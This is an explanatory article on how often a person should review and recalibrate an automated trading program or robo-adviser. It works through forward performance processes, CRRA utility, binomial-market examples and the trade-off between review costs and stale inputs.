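# How often a human should review an automated trading agent

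## What does it mean to review a machine less often than it trades?

In automated trading, a program buys and sells securities by following instructions its owner gave it in advance. Banks and funds use such programs to carry out their own strategies, and robo-advisers, online services that manage savings by algorithm, use them to invest for households. *Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (Liang, Strub and Wang, 2023) cites a 2019 estimate that algorithms account for 60 to 73% of trading in US shares. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) puts the savings managed by robo-advisers in the United States at more than $600 billion in 2019. In both settings, the program (the trading agent) trades far more often than the person it trades for (the principal) checks it and resets its inputs.

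Suppose an investor has $100,000 and a program that moves her money between one stock and cash every trading day. Every four weeks, or 20 trading days, she re-estimates how likely the stock is to rise and enters the new figure. This is a review, which papers on the subject call an interaction. The review interval, m, is the number of trading periods from one review to the next, here 20. If each review costs her 0.2% of her wealth in time and data, a dozen reviews cost about 2.4% in a year, whereas reviewing on each of 250 trading days would cost 39%. But by the end of each four weeks, the program is trading on a figure that is nearly a month old. A good interval keeps the sum of the review costs and the losses from outdated figures small, and under certain assumptions it is possible to calculate one.

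### Three clocks

The program trades every day, and the investor re-specifies its inputs every 20 days. She may judge the results on a different schedule, perhaps once a year. An investor who checks her balance and changes nothing has evaluated the program without re-specifying its inputs.

In *Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, which has the same main title as the later paper by Liang and colleagues, Angoshtari, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2016) explain why the clocks differ in practice. Clients and senior managers set the standard for judging a portfolio, and a senior manager follows a portfolio less closely than the subordinate who runs it. The paper's model nevertheless puts all three clocks on the same schedule to keep the mathematics manageable.

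In Liang and colleagues' model, the machine trades in every period, but evaluation happens only at periods m, 2m, 3m and so on, which is also when the principal supplies new inputs. Because evaluation and re-specification always coincide, the model can't be used to determine whether someone should look at results monthly but recalibrate once a year. Capponi and colleagues use separate schedules. In their numerical example, the machine trades monthly, the client restates her attitude to risk every few months, and the result that counts is the one at a fixed end date, after 36 months. Re-specification also happens at two frequencies, because market data reach the machine every month and only information about the client's own circumstances waits for a review.

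### What a review costs and what it repairs

In the expert model of Liang and colleagues, each review reduces wealth from x to αx. The cost, a share 1 − α of wealth, represents the time and effort of recalibrating the model. In *Robo-advising*, Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) instead assume that the investor bears a constant cost whenever the robo-adviser asks her to pick a portfolio herself, since she has to follow the markets to answer. A constant cost seems to describe an hour's attention better, because the hour does not become more expensive as the account grows. Under a proportional cost, a review that takes $200 from a $100,000 account takes $20,000 from a $10 million one. The proportional form is mathematically convenient because, with the utility function described below, the best interval no longer depends on the principal's wealth.

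The burden of reviewing must be weighed against drift, the movement of the true market or the client's preferences away from the machine's last inputs. A stock with a 60% chance of rising today may have a 55% chance in two weeks. Capponi and colleagues let a client's risk aversion vary with her age, the state of the economy, and personal shocks such as a change in income. A robo-adviser can adjust for age and the economy without asking her, but it can learn of personal shocks only through a review.

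A review can also introduce error. After a strong quarter, a client may feel more tolerant of risk than she really is. In the model of Capponi and colleagues, she reports her true risk aversion multiplied by a factor that depends on how far the market has, on average, beaten or missed expectations since the last review. These surprises average out over longer periods, so her reports are less biased when she makes them less often. Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, describes a similar pattern. Its customers ask about changing their risk scores mostly when markets are far up or far down, and it says they should change them "Not often".

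Alsabah and colleagues instead assume that the investor errs at random but is right on average, so an adviser gets closer to her true attitude by collecting more of her choices. Their results differ from those of Capponi and colleagues for two reasons. Capponi and colleagues assume that the client's errors follow the market, and their adviser acts on the latest report alone instead of pooling the answers. An adviser that pooled many market-driven reports might well recover part of what frequent reviews lose, though neither model includes such an adviser.

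### The expert and the client

Most of the theory concerns one of two principals. One is an expert who runs an automated trading system. Her attitude to risk stays fixed, but her estimate of the market goes stale, so at each review she studies the market again and supplies a new probability that the stock will rise.

The other is the client of a robo-adviser. She has no view on probabilities worth collecting, and instead supplies her willingness to take risk. Under Wealthfront's terms, a client picks a risk score, and her target mix of assets stays the same until she changes the score or the firm revises its portfolios. The robo-adviser in Revolut, a financial app, lets customers switch model portfolios only once a month.

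Liang and colleagues also give the two principals different aims. The expert weighs the review cost against the performance she loses to stale inputs. The client has no explicit review cost. She sets a tolerance, κ, for the gap between the position the machine holds and the position it would hold with fresh inputs, and reviews must be frequent enough to keep the gap within that limit. Her market inputs go stale too, because the robo-adviser follows the market in every period but can't act on new figures until she next reviews and approves its strategy. The adviser in Capponi and colleagues, by contrast, acts on market news without waiting for consent.

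### A market with two outcomes

Angoshtari et al. and Liang et al. both use the binomial market, which is simple enough to solve. Cash earns no interest. In each period the stock's price is multiplied by either u, which is greater than 1, or d, which is less than 1. The real probability of a rise is p. If that probability were q = (1 − d)/(u − d), the stock's average gain would be zero. An investor who believes that p exceeds q expects to profit from the stock. If p equals q, she has no reason to hold any.

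How much she should hold depends on her attitude to risk. Economists describe this with a utility function, a curve that gives each level of wealth a value and flattens as wealth grows, so that losing $1,000 hurts more than gaining $1,000 pleases. The models here mostly use CRRA utility, short for constant relative risk aversion:

U(x) = x^(1 − 1/θ) / (1 − 1/θ), or log x when θ = 1.

The number θ is the investor's risk tolerance, and its inverse, 1/θ, is her relative risk aversion. Under CRRA utility, the best share of wealth to put into the stock is the same for someone with $1,000 as for someone with $1 million.

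For a single period that share is G/(u − d), where

G = [(p/q)^θ − ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^θ] / [q(p/q)^θ + (1 − q)((1 − p)/(1 − q))^θ].

The formula follows from two conditions. Let A = (p/q)^θ and B = ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^θ. At the best position, one more dollar of stock would add as much expected utility through a rise as it would remove through a fall. With CRRA utility, this means that the ratio of her wealth after a rise to her wealth after a fall must be A/B. The second condition is her budget. Whatever she holds, q times her wealth after a rise plus 1 − q times her wealth after a fall equals her wealth today, x. Solving the two conditions gives wealth of xA/(qA + (1 − q)B) after a rise and xB/(qA + (1 − q)B) after a fall. The difference between these amounts is G times x. Each dollar of stock creates a difference of u − d between the two outcomes, so she needs G/(u − d) dollars of stock for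 every dollar she owns.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the expert's problem with p = 0.6, u = 1.2, d = 0.8 and θ = 5. Then q is 0.5, A is 1.2^5 = 2.488 and B is 0.8^5 = 0.328, so G is about 1.53 and the position is about 3.84 times wealth. An investor with $100,000 borrows $284,000 and holds $384,000 of stock. One rise increases her wealth to about $177,000, and one fall reduces it to $23,000, a loss of 77%. Angoshtari and colleagues derive a limit of five times wealth from the rule that wealth may never turn negative. At that limit, a single fall would leave her with nothing.

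The main worked example in this literature is that aggressive. This is easy to miss because Liang and colleagues describe the investor's θ of 5 as her relative risk aversion, although θ in their utility function is its inverse, risk tolerance. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 5 would put about 20% of her wealth into this stock. Their reported results fit a tolerance of 5, which is a risk aversion of 0.2.

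Few estimates of people's actual attitudes to risk come near that figure. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) pools 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, it finds a mean relative risk aversion of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance, which corresponds to a θ between 1 and about 0.14. The table applies the formula to the same stock for several values of θ. Its last column shows how an investor fares over six rises and four falls, the most likely mix over ten periods when p is 0.6.

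| Risk tolerance θ | Relative risk aversion 1/θ | Stock held, as a multiple of wealth | Wealth lost in one fall | Wealth after six rises and four falls, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.84 | 77% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.51 | 10% | 1.16 |
| 0.14 | 7 | 0.14 | 3% | 1.06 |

The investor with θ = 5 loses 91% of her money over ten periods in which the stock gains 22%. Her choices are still consistent with her utility function, because rare runs of rises would make her rich enough to outweigh the usual outcome. Few people would recognise this preference as their own, so a review interval calculated for her may not suit an ordinary saver.

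Under the same formula, stale inputs cause larger errors for a bolder investor. Suppose p falls from 0.6 to 0.55 between reviews. With θ = 5, the right position falls from 3.84 to 2.32 times the investor's wealth, so until the next review the machine holds excess stock worth about one and a half times her wealth. With θ = 0.5, the right position falls from 51% of her wealth to 25%, so the excess is about a quarter of her wealth. A change in the client can cause the same error as a change in the market. If p stays at 0.6 but her tolerance drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the right position again falls from 51% to about 25%.

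Liang and colleagues attach no calendar unit to their periods, so an interval of three periods in their binomial example does not mean three days. The stock in that example moves 20% in every period, too much for a period to be a day. Capponi and colleagues set the volatility of the overall stock market at 20% a year, and the example's stock has almost exactly that much in a single period.

### Where the question comes from

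Capponi and colleagues posed the question formally for clients in a paper whose final version appeared in *Management Science* in 2022. They measured the average difference, over the investment period, between the client's true risk tolerance and the one the adviser acts on, and asked which review interval makes that difference smallest.

A year later, Liang and colleagues published a paper in *Mathematical Finance* that covers both the expert and the client in one binomial framework. They credit Capponi and colleagues with many of the ideas behind their client case and present the expert's problem as new. They took the forward performance process from Angoshtari and colleagues. This is a utility function that starts from today's preferences and moves forward in time with no fixed end date.

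*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) continues this line of work by dropping the assumption that a client can state her risk aversion as a number. The robo-adviser proposes an investment, the client scores it, and the adviser revises its estimate of her risk aversion and proposes another until she is satisfied. It then uses that estimate until the next review. A single review can therefore take several rounds, and the effort involved would depend on how quickly her scores lead to a proposal she accepts.

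## What should the machine aim for between reviews?

The formula for the best stock position requires a utility function for wealth at the end of the period. A machine that trades alone for 20 periods needs one for each period, and perhaps for later periods too if the client misses her next review.

The usual method is to maximise expected utility at a fixed end date. At the start, the investor specifies the end date, a model of the market up to that date, and a utility function for her final wealth. The machine then works backward. For the last trading period, it finds the best position at every possible level of wealth and records the resulting expected utility. Those values serve as the utility function for the period before, and the machine repeats the calculation until it reaches today. Marek Musiela and Thaleia Zariphopoulou, the mathematicians who developed the main alternative, call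 this "backward" utility, according to *Forward indifference valuation and hedging of basis risk under partial information* (2021).

All three inputs are hard to supply for a machine that trades under periodic review. Angoshtari (2022), in *Predictable Forward Performance Processes in Complete Markets*, points out that portfolio managers trust a market model for far less time than they expect to stay invested, which is why they recalibrate. To supply the final utility function, a client of 35 must state how she will value money at 65. Angoshtari and colleagues think she is more likely to know her attitude to risk now, or the portfolio she wants now. In support, they cite a note by the economist Fischer Black, first written in 1968.

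The end date is a problem even when the client can name one. Liang and colleagues imagine a client who reaches her end date and forgets to withdraw her money. If she chose five years, then on the first day of the sixth year the machine still holds her stock but no longer has an objective. It could sell everything, keep the positions, or begin another five-year plan, and the original calculation gives no reason to prefer any of these.

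Angoshtari and Duan (2024), in *Rank-Dependent Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, consider several ways to invest when each market model is valid for less time than the investment lasts. An investor could treat every review interval as a separate investment, but then she never plans beyond the next review. She could predict how the model's inputs will change, which is difficult, or prepare for the worst change within some range, which tends to produce very cautious positions. A few objectives, such as maximising expected log wealth in certain markets, give the same answer over short and long horizons, but most do not. Angoshtari and Duan favour forward performance processes, which provide an objective that uses each set of inputs only once it becomes available.

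### Starting from today's preferences

Musiela and Zariphopoulou introduced the idea in the early 2000s for markets with continuous trading. The investor states her utility function for today, and the functions for later dates follow from it and from how the market develops.

Henderson and Hobson (2006), in *Horizon-Unbiased Utility Functions*, arrived at a similar idea from a different problem. An investor owns one indivisible asset, such as a private business, and must decide when to sell it. If her utility function favours early or late dates for their own sake, that bias will influence the calculated sale date. Henderson and Hobson therefore require that, without the asset, she would be indifferent between all horizons. For CRRA utility with relative risk aversion R, this leaves only one possible function of time t and wealth x:

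U(t, x) = e^(−βt) x^(1 − R) / (1 − R), where β = (1 − R)r + (1 − R)λ²/(2R).

Here r is the interest rate and λ is the stock's Sharpe ratio, its expected return above cash divided by its volatility. The first term of β converts future wealth into today's money. The second compensates for the market return that money tied up in the business cannot earn.

In continuous time, the utility function changes according to a stochastic differential equation that is usually intractable, with no distinct step from one function to the next. Angoshtari and colleagues used discrete dates to make the steps explicit. They also required the process to be predictable, meaning that the investor knows at each date which utility function will apply at the next. A machine needs this property because it cannot maximise a function it will learn only at the end of the interval.

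Liang and colleagues extended the definition to review intervals of m trading periods. Let X_n be wealth after n periods, and let F_n be everything known at that time, including the market inputs for the current interval. A sequence of functions U_0, U_m, U_2m and so on is an m-forward process if it meets four conditions:

1. U_0 is fixed at the start, and the information F_(k−1)m available at the start of each interval determines U_km, the function for its end.
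2. Each U_km is a utility function, with a slope that is infinite at zero wealth and approaches zero at very high wealth.
3. For every strategy that keeps wealth from turning negative, U_(k−1)m(X_(k−1)m) ≥ E[U_km(X_km) | F_(k−1)m].
4. For at least one such strategy, with wealth X*, U_(k−1)m(X*_(k−1)m) = E[U_km(X*_km) | F_(k−1)m].

Expected utility stays constant from one review to the next under the best strategy and never rises under any other. Probability theorists call a quantity with no expected change a martingale, and one that never rises on average a supermartingale.

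These conditions make the best strategy time-consistent, which means that a plan chosen today will still be the best plan tomorrow. Suppose a strategy keeps expected utility constant over two intervals. Switching to another strategy at the review between them would gain nothing, because no alternative can raise expected utility from that point.

### Finding the next utility function

The ordinary investment problem starts with a utility function for the end of the period and works out what today's wealth is worth. To build a forward process, the machine has to solve the problem in reverse. It knows U_0 and looks for a function U_m such that, for every level of wealth x,

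U_0(x) = the largest achievable value of E[U_m(X_m)].

Angoshtari and colleagues call this the inverse investment problem. They make it manageable by working with marginal utility, U′(x), the value of one more dollar to someone with wealth x. The inverse marginal function, I(y), reverses the relationship and gives the level of wealth at which one more dollar is worth y. In these terms, the problem becomes

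I_0(y) = E_Q[I_m(y dQ/dP)].

P stands for the real probabilities and Q for the probabilities under which the stock would be a fair bet. For each possible path of the stock, dQ/dP is the path's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. If the probability of a rise is p under P and q under Q, the ratio over a single period is q/p after a rise and (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a fall.

The equation is the investor's budget in another form. On each path, her best strategy leaves her with the wealth at which one more dollar is worth U_0′(x) times dQ/dP. If a path is more likely than the fair-bet probabilities imply, dQ/dP is below 1 and she arranges to be richer on that path. As in the single-period case, her final wealth averaged under Q equals her starting wealth x. Writing y for U_0′(x), so that x = I_0(y), gives the equation above.

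With m = 20, the stock can follow 2^20 paths, more than a million. Liang and colleagues prove that the machine does not have to handle them all at once, because the equation splits into 20 one-period equations. It finds I_1 from I_0, then I_2 from I_1, and continues to I_20. The first of these is

I_0(y) = q I_1(yq/p) + (1 − q) I_1(y(1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For CRRA utility, U_0′(x) = x^(−1/θ), so I_0(y) = y^(−θ). Suppose that I_1 has the same shape, I_1(y) = δy^(−θ), for some constant δ. Every term then contains y^(−θ), which cancels and leaves

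δ = 1 / [p^θ q^(1−θ) + (1 − p)^θ (1 − q)^(1−θ)].

Inverting I_1 gives a marginal utility of δ^(1/θ) x^(−1/θ), so U_1 = δ^(1/θ) U_0. Each further period multiplies the function by another such factor:

U_m = δ_1^(1/θ) × δ_2^(1/θ) × … × δ_m^(1/θ) × U_0,

where δ_i uses the values of p and q for period i. When θ = 1, δ equals 1 and the log function drops by a constant instead.

For the stock with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 and the bold investor with θ = 5, the two terms in the denominator are 0.07776 × 16 = 1.244 and 0.01024 × 16 = 0.164. Their sum is 1.408, so δ is 0.710. The fifth root of δ is 0.934, so her utility function shrinks by about 6.6% a period, and after 12 periods it is 0.44 times the original.

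A hand calculation confirms that the best strategy keeps expected utility constant. Let her starting wealth be 1, so that U_0(1) = 1/0.8 = 1.25. Her best position is 3.84 times her wealth, which leaves her with 1.767 after a rise and 0.233 after a fall. U_0 gives these outcomes the values 1.971 and 0.389, and their average with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 is 1.339. Multiplying by 0.934 gives 1.25, exactly what she started with. Other positions fall short:

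| Stock held, as a multiple of wealth | Wealth after a rise | Wealth after a fall | Expected utility under U_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.167 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.201 |
| 3.84 | 1.77 | 0.23 | 1.250 |
| 4.9 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.230 |

The function shrinks because it reflects what the investor could have earned in the meantime, not because she is losing interest in money. She values $100,000 today as much as a certain $108,900 one period later, because she can do that well on average in the market after allowing for risk. For an investor with θ = 0.5, the equivalent sum is only about $101,000. Her utility, −1/x, is negative, so multiplying it by 1.010 also lowers it. Liang and colleagues show that the function can never rise from one review to the next, because keeping everything in cash is always allowed and condition 3 applies to that strategy too.

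Henderson and Hobson's discount factor measures the same opportunity cost. With no interest and the example stock's Sharpe ratio of 0.204, their formula gives multipliers of 0.920 for θ = 5 and 1.010 for θ = 0.5. The small difference for the bold investor arises because they assume she can trade continuously.

Under CRRA utility, the multiplier applies equally to every outcome, so it doesn't affect the machine's position. A machine that reused U_0 in every period would make the same trades. The forward process adds a common scale for comparing results at different dates. If a machine has perfect inputs and reviews are free, its expected utility at any later date equals its starting value, so any shortfall measures the loss from stale inputs and review costs. The calculation of the expert's best interval relies on this scale.

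### The mean-variance alternative

Many portfolio models instead maximise expected final wealth minus a penalty for its variance. This mean-variance objective is easy to explain to clients, but over several periods it is time-inconsistent. At the start, the variance includes the gap between expected final wealth after a good first period and after a bad one. Once the first period is over, that gap no longer counts, so the best plan changes.

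Suppose a client with $100,000 can buy the example stock and wants the highest expected wealth minus variance after two periods, with wealth measured in units of $100,000. The best plan from the start is to hold $54,300 of stock in the first period, then $43,400 if the stock rises or $65,100 if it falls. But if she applies the same objective again after the first period, she will choose to hold $52,100 in both cases. After a fall, that is $13,000 less than in her original plan.

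A designer has to decide whether the machine should follow the client's original plan or allow for her later changes to it. A precommitted strategy keeps to the original plan regardless of those changes. An equilibrium strategy takes the best position today given that she will re-optimise later, which here means $52,100 in both periods. Liang and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which approach robo-advisers should use. Capponi and colleagues use equilibrium strategies, while Cui and colleagues replace the objective with utility functions derived from it. Liang and colleagues also find it plausible to treat the machine as a commitment device that holds the client to her first plan. Reviews would make this harder, because a client who checked after a loss would find the machine holding more stock than was now optimal under her own objective.

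Forward processes avoid the choice because the plan made at the start remains the best one. Ordinary expected utility with a fixed end date has the same advantage, so the reasons to prefer a forward process are that its horizon is flexible and that it uses market inputs only as they arrive.

### Where the construction can fail

A solution to the inverse problem does not always exist, and there can be more than one. For CRRA utility in the binomial market a solution always exists, but it is not unique when

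θ = ln[(1 − q)/q] / ln[p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q)].

The exception does not affect the worked example, where q is 0.5 and the formula gives a critical tolerance of zero. For a stock that rises 20% with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls 10%, the critical tolerance is about 0.63. This corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 1.6, which is an ordinary attitude to risk. At that value, many functions satisfy the equation, because a small repeating ripple added to I_1 cancels out between the rise and the fall. Angoshtari and colleagues call the case pathological and leave open which solution is the "correct" one. Liang and colleagues keep the CRRA solution as the natural candidate, which seems reasonable because it preserves the client's stated attitude to risk.

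For other starting functions, the designer has to check a set of conditions case by case. These conditions guarantee a unique solution, but a solution may exist even when they fail, and Liang and colleagues list how to construct it as an open problem. Less is known in continuous time. Bensaid, Matoussi and Zariphopoulou (2026) report in *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein–Zin recursive paradigm* that general results on existence and uniqueness are still lacking. The designer must also choose how strongly random market news moves the utility function, which the backward method determines as part of its solution.

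Angoshtari later extended the theory beyond two-outcome stocks by proving that predictable forward processes exist in a wide class of complete markets. In these markets, trading can reproduce any payoff within an interval once the investor knows the market's parameters. The machine may trade at set times or continuously. The one-period equation becomes an integral equation, which Angoshtari solved explicitly for a family of utility functions that includes CRRA.

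Angoshtari and Duan add rank-dependent utility, which accounts for people's tendency to overweight rare, extreme outcomes. This weighting makes ordinary plans time-inconsistent. In an earlier continuous-time version, the weighting was compatible with a forward process only if it had one specific form, because with any other form the investor would hold no stock. Updating the weighting only at separate dates removes that restriction, so a robo-adviser could in principle re-estimate it at every review.

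Chong and Liang (2024), in *Robust forward investment and consumption under drift and volatility uncertainties*, build uncertainty about the market into the utility function. Their investor knows only a range for each stock's expected return and for the part of its volatility specific to that stock, and picks the strategy with the best worst case. Liang and colleagues instead have their machine trade between reviews as if its inputs were exact, and consider the worst case only when they compare review intervals. A machine that used Chong and Liang's approach would already allow for drift in its positions, so it might need fewer reviews, though their paper does not address how often to review.

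The most recent extension, by Bensaid and colleagues in September 2026, covers investors who both invest their wealth and spend from it. It builds on Epstein–Zin utility, which separates a person's dislike of risk from her willingness to move spending between dates. In the usual version, she fixes her rule for combining present spending and future prospects at the start. Bensaid and colleagues let the rule change as information arrives, because people's preferences often change after large market moves or losses.

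### Would the client agree?

A client states U_0 when she opens an account. The machine derives U_20 from U_0 and its market inputs. She never sees U_20 and might reject it if she did.

A remark by Henderson and Hobson partly answers this objection. They explain that their function combines the investor's preferences with the best use she can make of the market afterwards, so it does not represent her preferences directly. On this reading, it makes little sense to ask a client whether U_20 matches her feelings about money. She can more usefully judge the positions that U_20 would lead the machine to take.

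With CRRA utility, those positions imply the same attitude to risk that she first stated. *Power Forward Performance in Semimartingale Markets with Stochastic Integrated Factors* (2022) cites a proof by Strub and Zhou that risk preferences stay constant over time if and only if the initial utility function is CRRA. *Explicit Description of HARA Forward Utilities and Their Optimal Portfolios* (2013) contains a related theorem for continuous trading, that a forward utility of the power type must keep its risk-aversion exponent fixed. A client whose attitude is stable can therefore accept the later functions without much worry. But if she loses her job and her risk tolerance halves, the forward process can't reflect this, and the machine will keep taking the old amount of risk until she reports the change.

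Other starting functions pose the opposite problem, because the client's attitude to risk can shift when nothing in her life has changed. Liang and colleagues work through a utility function whose inverse marginal is y^(−θ) + y^(−2θ). Her risk tolerance then lies between θ and 2θ and rises with her wealth. With θ = 2.5, the example stock, and wealth again measured in units of $100,000, a client with $200,000 starts with a tolerance of 3.75. Twelve periods later, the forward process gives someone with the same $200,000 a tolerance of only 2.85. With θ = 0.4, which is closer to an ordinary saver, tolerance falls only from 0.6 to 0.595. *Forward Exponential Performances* (2011) describes how risk aversion may even move at random with the market under exponential utility, where the best dollar amount of stock does not depend on wealth. A client could reasonably object to any large shift that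 she neither asked for nor caused.

The client who forgets to withdraw may object even if her utility is CRRA. Liang and colleagues would have the machine continue to follow her earlier preferences, so it keeps the same share of her wealth in stock if the market inputs stay the same. That suits someone who was saving for no particular purpose. But if she chose five years because she planned to buy a house, she would probably want the money in cash by then. Today's utility function doesn't include the house, so the machine would need a separate instruction.

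Reviews limit how long an unwelcome function can operate. In Liang and colleagues' robo-advising model, the adviser drops the derived function at each review and starts again from the preferences the client reports. A longer interval between reviews leaves more of the client's trading to a function she has not approved.

Wang and Wong offer a practical way to obtain her approval without showing her a utility function. Their robo-adviser asks her to score each proposal before the outcome is known, and it can present the proposal as possible gains and losses with their probabilities. Her score applies only to the current proposal, although a forward process carries the result into later periods. An adviser could also test the utility functions for later periods by asking her to score the positions it would take several periods ahead, after a run of gains and after a run of losses.

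## Does a longer gap between reviews change how the machine trades?

Suppose two machines start with the same wealth, utility function and market inputs. One derives a new utility function every trading day, and the other every 20 days. Liang and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that both make the same trades if they have the values of p, u and d for all 20 days at the start. The values may differ from day to day, so an expert could enter a 60% chance of a rise for the first ten days and 55% for the next ten.

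The proof first shows that both machines arrive at the same utility function, U_20. The daily machine's best strategy keeps expected utility constant each day, so it also keeps it constant over all 20 days, and no other strategy does better. Its U_20 therefore meets every condition for a 20-day function. Since the 20-day equation splits into 20 one-day equations, each with a single solution, no other function meets them. (At the critical risk tolerance where several solutions exist, two machines that picked different ones would trade differently.)

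The proof then compares wealth. Let ρ_i be q_i/p_i if the stock rises on day i and (1 − q_i)/(1 − p_i) if it falls. The daily machine's best trade leaves it with wealth X_i such that

U_i′(X_i) = ρ_i U_(i−1)′(X_(i−1)).

Applying this 20 times gives U_20′(X_20) = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_20 × U_0′(x). The product of the ρ's is the path's dQ/dP, the factor the 20-day machine uses directly, so both machines finish with the same wealth on every path. In a binomial market, only one sequence of trades leads to a given set of final outcomes, so their daily trades must match too.

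In this theory, a longer gap between reviews does harm only when the expert's inputs turn out to be wrong. An expert who could enter correct figures for the whole of next year would get the same trades as under daily review and save the cost of the reviews in between. In Liang and colleagues' model of automated trading, the expert enters one value of p, and the machine applies it until the next review. If the true p moves in the meantime, the machine still trades exactly as it would if the expert re-entered the old value every morning.

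### Why the machine ignores later periods

The formula for wealth also shows that the machine's first trade depends only on U_0 and the first day's inputs. Even if it already has the figures for day two, it doesn't use them until then. Economists call such a strategy myopic. Classical investors, who maximise expected utility at a fixed end date, generally do take later conditions into account.

Liang and colleagues compare the two with the utility function described earlier, whose inverse marginal is y^(−θ) + y^(−2θ). With θ = 2, a client with $200,000 (wealth of 2 in units of $100,000) has a marginal utility of 1, because y = 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2. Her risk tolerance is 3. The stock again has u = 1.2, d = 0.8 and q = 0.5. The chance of a rise is 0.6 in the first period, and everyone knows the second-period chance in advance.

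For each period i, let

a_i = p_i²/q + (1 − p_i)²/(1 − q) and b_i = p_i⁴/q³ + (1 − p_i)⁴/(1 − q)³.

In the first period, a_1 is 1.04 and b_1 is 1.2416. The forward machine's next inverse marginal function is I_1(y) = y^(−2)/a_1 + y^(−4)/b_1. After a rise, marginal utility is 0.5/0.6, so wealth is 3.055. After a fall, marginal utility is 0.5/0.4, so wealth is 0.945. Dividing the difference in wealth by u − d = 0.4 gives a stock position of 5.27, or $527,000. This calculation doesn't use the second period's p.

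A classical investor applies the original utility function at the end of the second period. She first has to find λ, the marginal utility of her starting wealth, from her budget:

a_1 a_2 λ^(−2) + b_1 b_2 λ^(−4) = 2.

Her first position is then (0.8 a_2 λ^(−2) + 1.664 b_2 λ^(−4)) / 0.4, which depends on the second period. The table gives stock positions in units of $100,000.

| p in the second period | Classical investor, first period | Forward machine, first period | Forward machine, second period after a rise |
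|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.34 | 5.27 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5.40 | 5.27 | 8.26 |
| 0.7 | 5.52 | 5.27 | 12.58 |

The classical investor buys more in the first period if the second looks good, because she expects to end up richer and so more tolerant of risk. The forward machine works from a fixed starting function, and a better second period lowers U_2 by just enough to leave U_1 unchanged, so its first trade stays the same. The two positions differ slightly even when there is nothing to gain in the second period, because the investor then applies U_0 to her wealth after the first period, while the machine applies U_1, which is a little less tolerant of risk.

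The formula that Liang and colleagues print for the classical investor makes this difference look much larger. It uses U_0′(x), which is 1 here, in place of λ, and so gives positions of 6.16, 7.25 and 10.58. The last is impossible for someone with wealth of 2, because any position above 10 would bankrupt her if the price fell. A position of 10.58 is right for an investor who starts with $367,000. Their conclusion that the forward machine is myopic and the classical investor is not still holds after the correction, but the practical difference is small. If the second period's p is 0.7, a classical investor who makes the forward machine's first trade and then trades optimally loses the equivalent of less than $30 out of $200,000, judged by her own utility function.

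The difference grows with the horizon. If p stays at 0.6, the classical investor's first position is 5.34 with one period to go, 5.40 with two and 5.94 with twelve. As the horizon lengthens, it approaches 6.70, the position a CRRA investor with θ = 4 would hold. In *Portfolio turnpikes*, Dybvig, Rogers and Back prove general results of this kind for investors whose preferences at high wealth resemble power utility, the family that includes CRRA. They also warn that convergence often takes too long to matter. In this example, twelve periods cover less than half the distance from 5.34 to 6.70, and with such a volatile stock, a period is roughly a year.

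The classical investor therefore needs to know her end date before she makes her first trade. The forward machine holds 5.27 whether the next review is one period away or twelve, so a late review doesn't make any earlier trade wrong.

The classical investor is also myopic if she has CRRA utility and p is known in advance, because a better second period only multiplies her utility function by a constant. *Investing for the Short and the Long Term* traces this result to papers by Mossin, Samuelson and Hakansson between 1968 and 1970. Most of Liang and colleagues' calculations use CRRA principals, and for these the choice between forward and classical utility therefore does not change the trades.

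Liang and colleagues hypothesize that forward strategies are also myopic in more general markets, including those Angoshtari studied. In Angoshtari's markets too, the inputs are known for the whole interval.

### Why the utility function falls over time

Because holding cash is always allowed, the utility function can never rise from one review to the next:

U_m(x) ≤ U_0(x) for every x.

The function for the end of a 20-day interval is therefore usually lower than the function for the end of a 5-day one. By Proposition 1, a machine that updates its function daily reaches the same U_20 on day 20, so the lower function is not a penalty for reviewing rarely.

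The function falls further when the market offers better opportunities. For log utility, it drops each period by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). With q = 0.5, the drop is 0.020 when p is 0.6 and 0.082 when p is 0.7, so one period in the better market lowers the function about as much as four in the other. When p equals q, the function doesn't change. Angoshtari and colleagues explain that an investor has no reason to change her measure of performance in a market without opportunities.

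Musiela and Zariphopoulou found the same pattern for one class of continuous-time forward processes, in which the utility function depends on wealth and on a kind of clock that advances with the square of the stock's Sharpe ratio. *Forward indifference valuation and hedging of basis risk under partial information* notes that the clock depends only on the market, while the function's form depends only on the investor's initial preferences. Other continuous-time processes can rise as well as fall. Their later functions respond to news not available at the start, so the cash argument limits only their average.

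### Is it a mistake to ignore the future?

In the two-period example, the classical investor gains almost nothing from looking ahead, and doing so exposes her to errors in her forecasts. Suppose the expert enters 0.7 for the second period when the correct figure is 0.5. A classical machine holds about $18,000 too much stock from the first period onwards. A forward machine has the same figure but doesn't use it until the second period begins, so a review before then could correct it in time.

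Myopia also makes a delegated machine easier to check, because a supervisor can work out what it should hold from its current wealth, its current utility function and today's p, u and d. She doesn't have to judge whether a surprising trade is based on a sensible forecast for next month.

*Optimal investment and consumption under forward utilities with relative performance concerns* (2025) finds a similar advantage for fund managers who measure themselves against rivals. A manager using a forward criterion needs to know only what the rivals have done so far, while one with a fixed end date usually has to assume what they will do until then.

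These advantages seem worth a loss of $30. But the calculation assumes that the machine can move to any position tomorrow at no cost. Ignoring the future becomes a defect when today's trade restricts the machine's later choices.

### What would break the equivalence

Trading costs are the most obvious case. Suppose p is 0.6 now and will be 0.5 from the next period on. For a client with $100,000 and CRRA utility with θ = 0.5, the forward machine buys $51,000 of stock and sells all of it one period later. If each trade costs 2% of its value, the two trades use up the stock's entire expected gain of 4%, so a machine that took the next period into account would not have bought.

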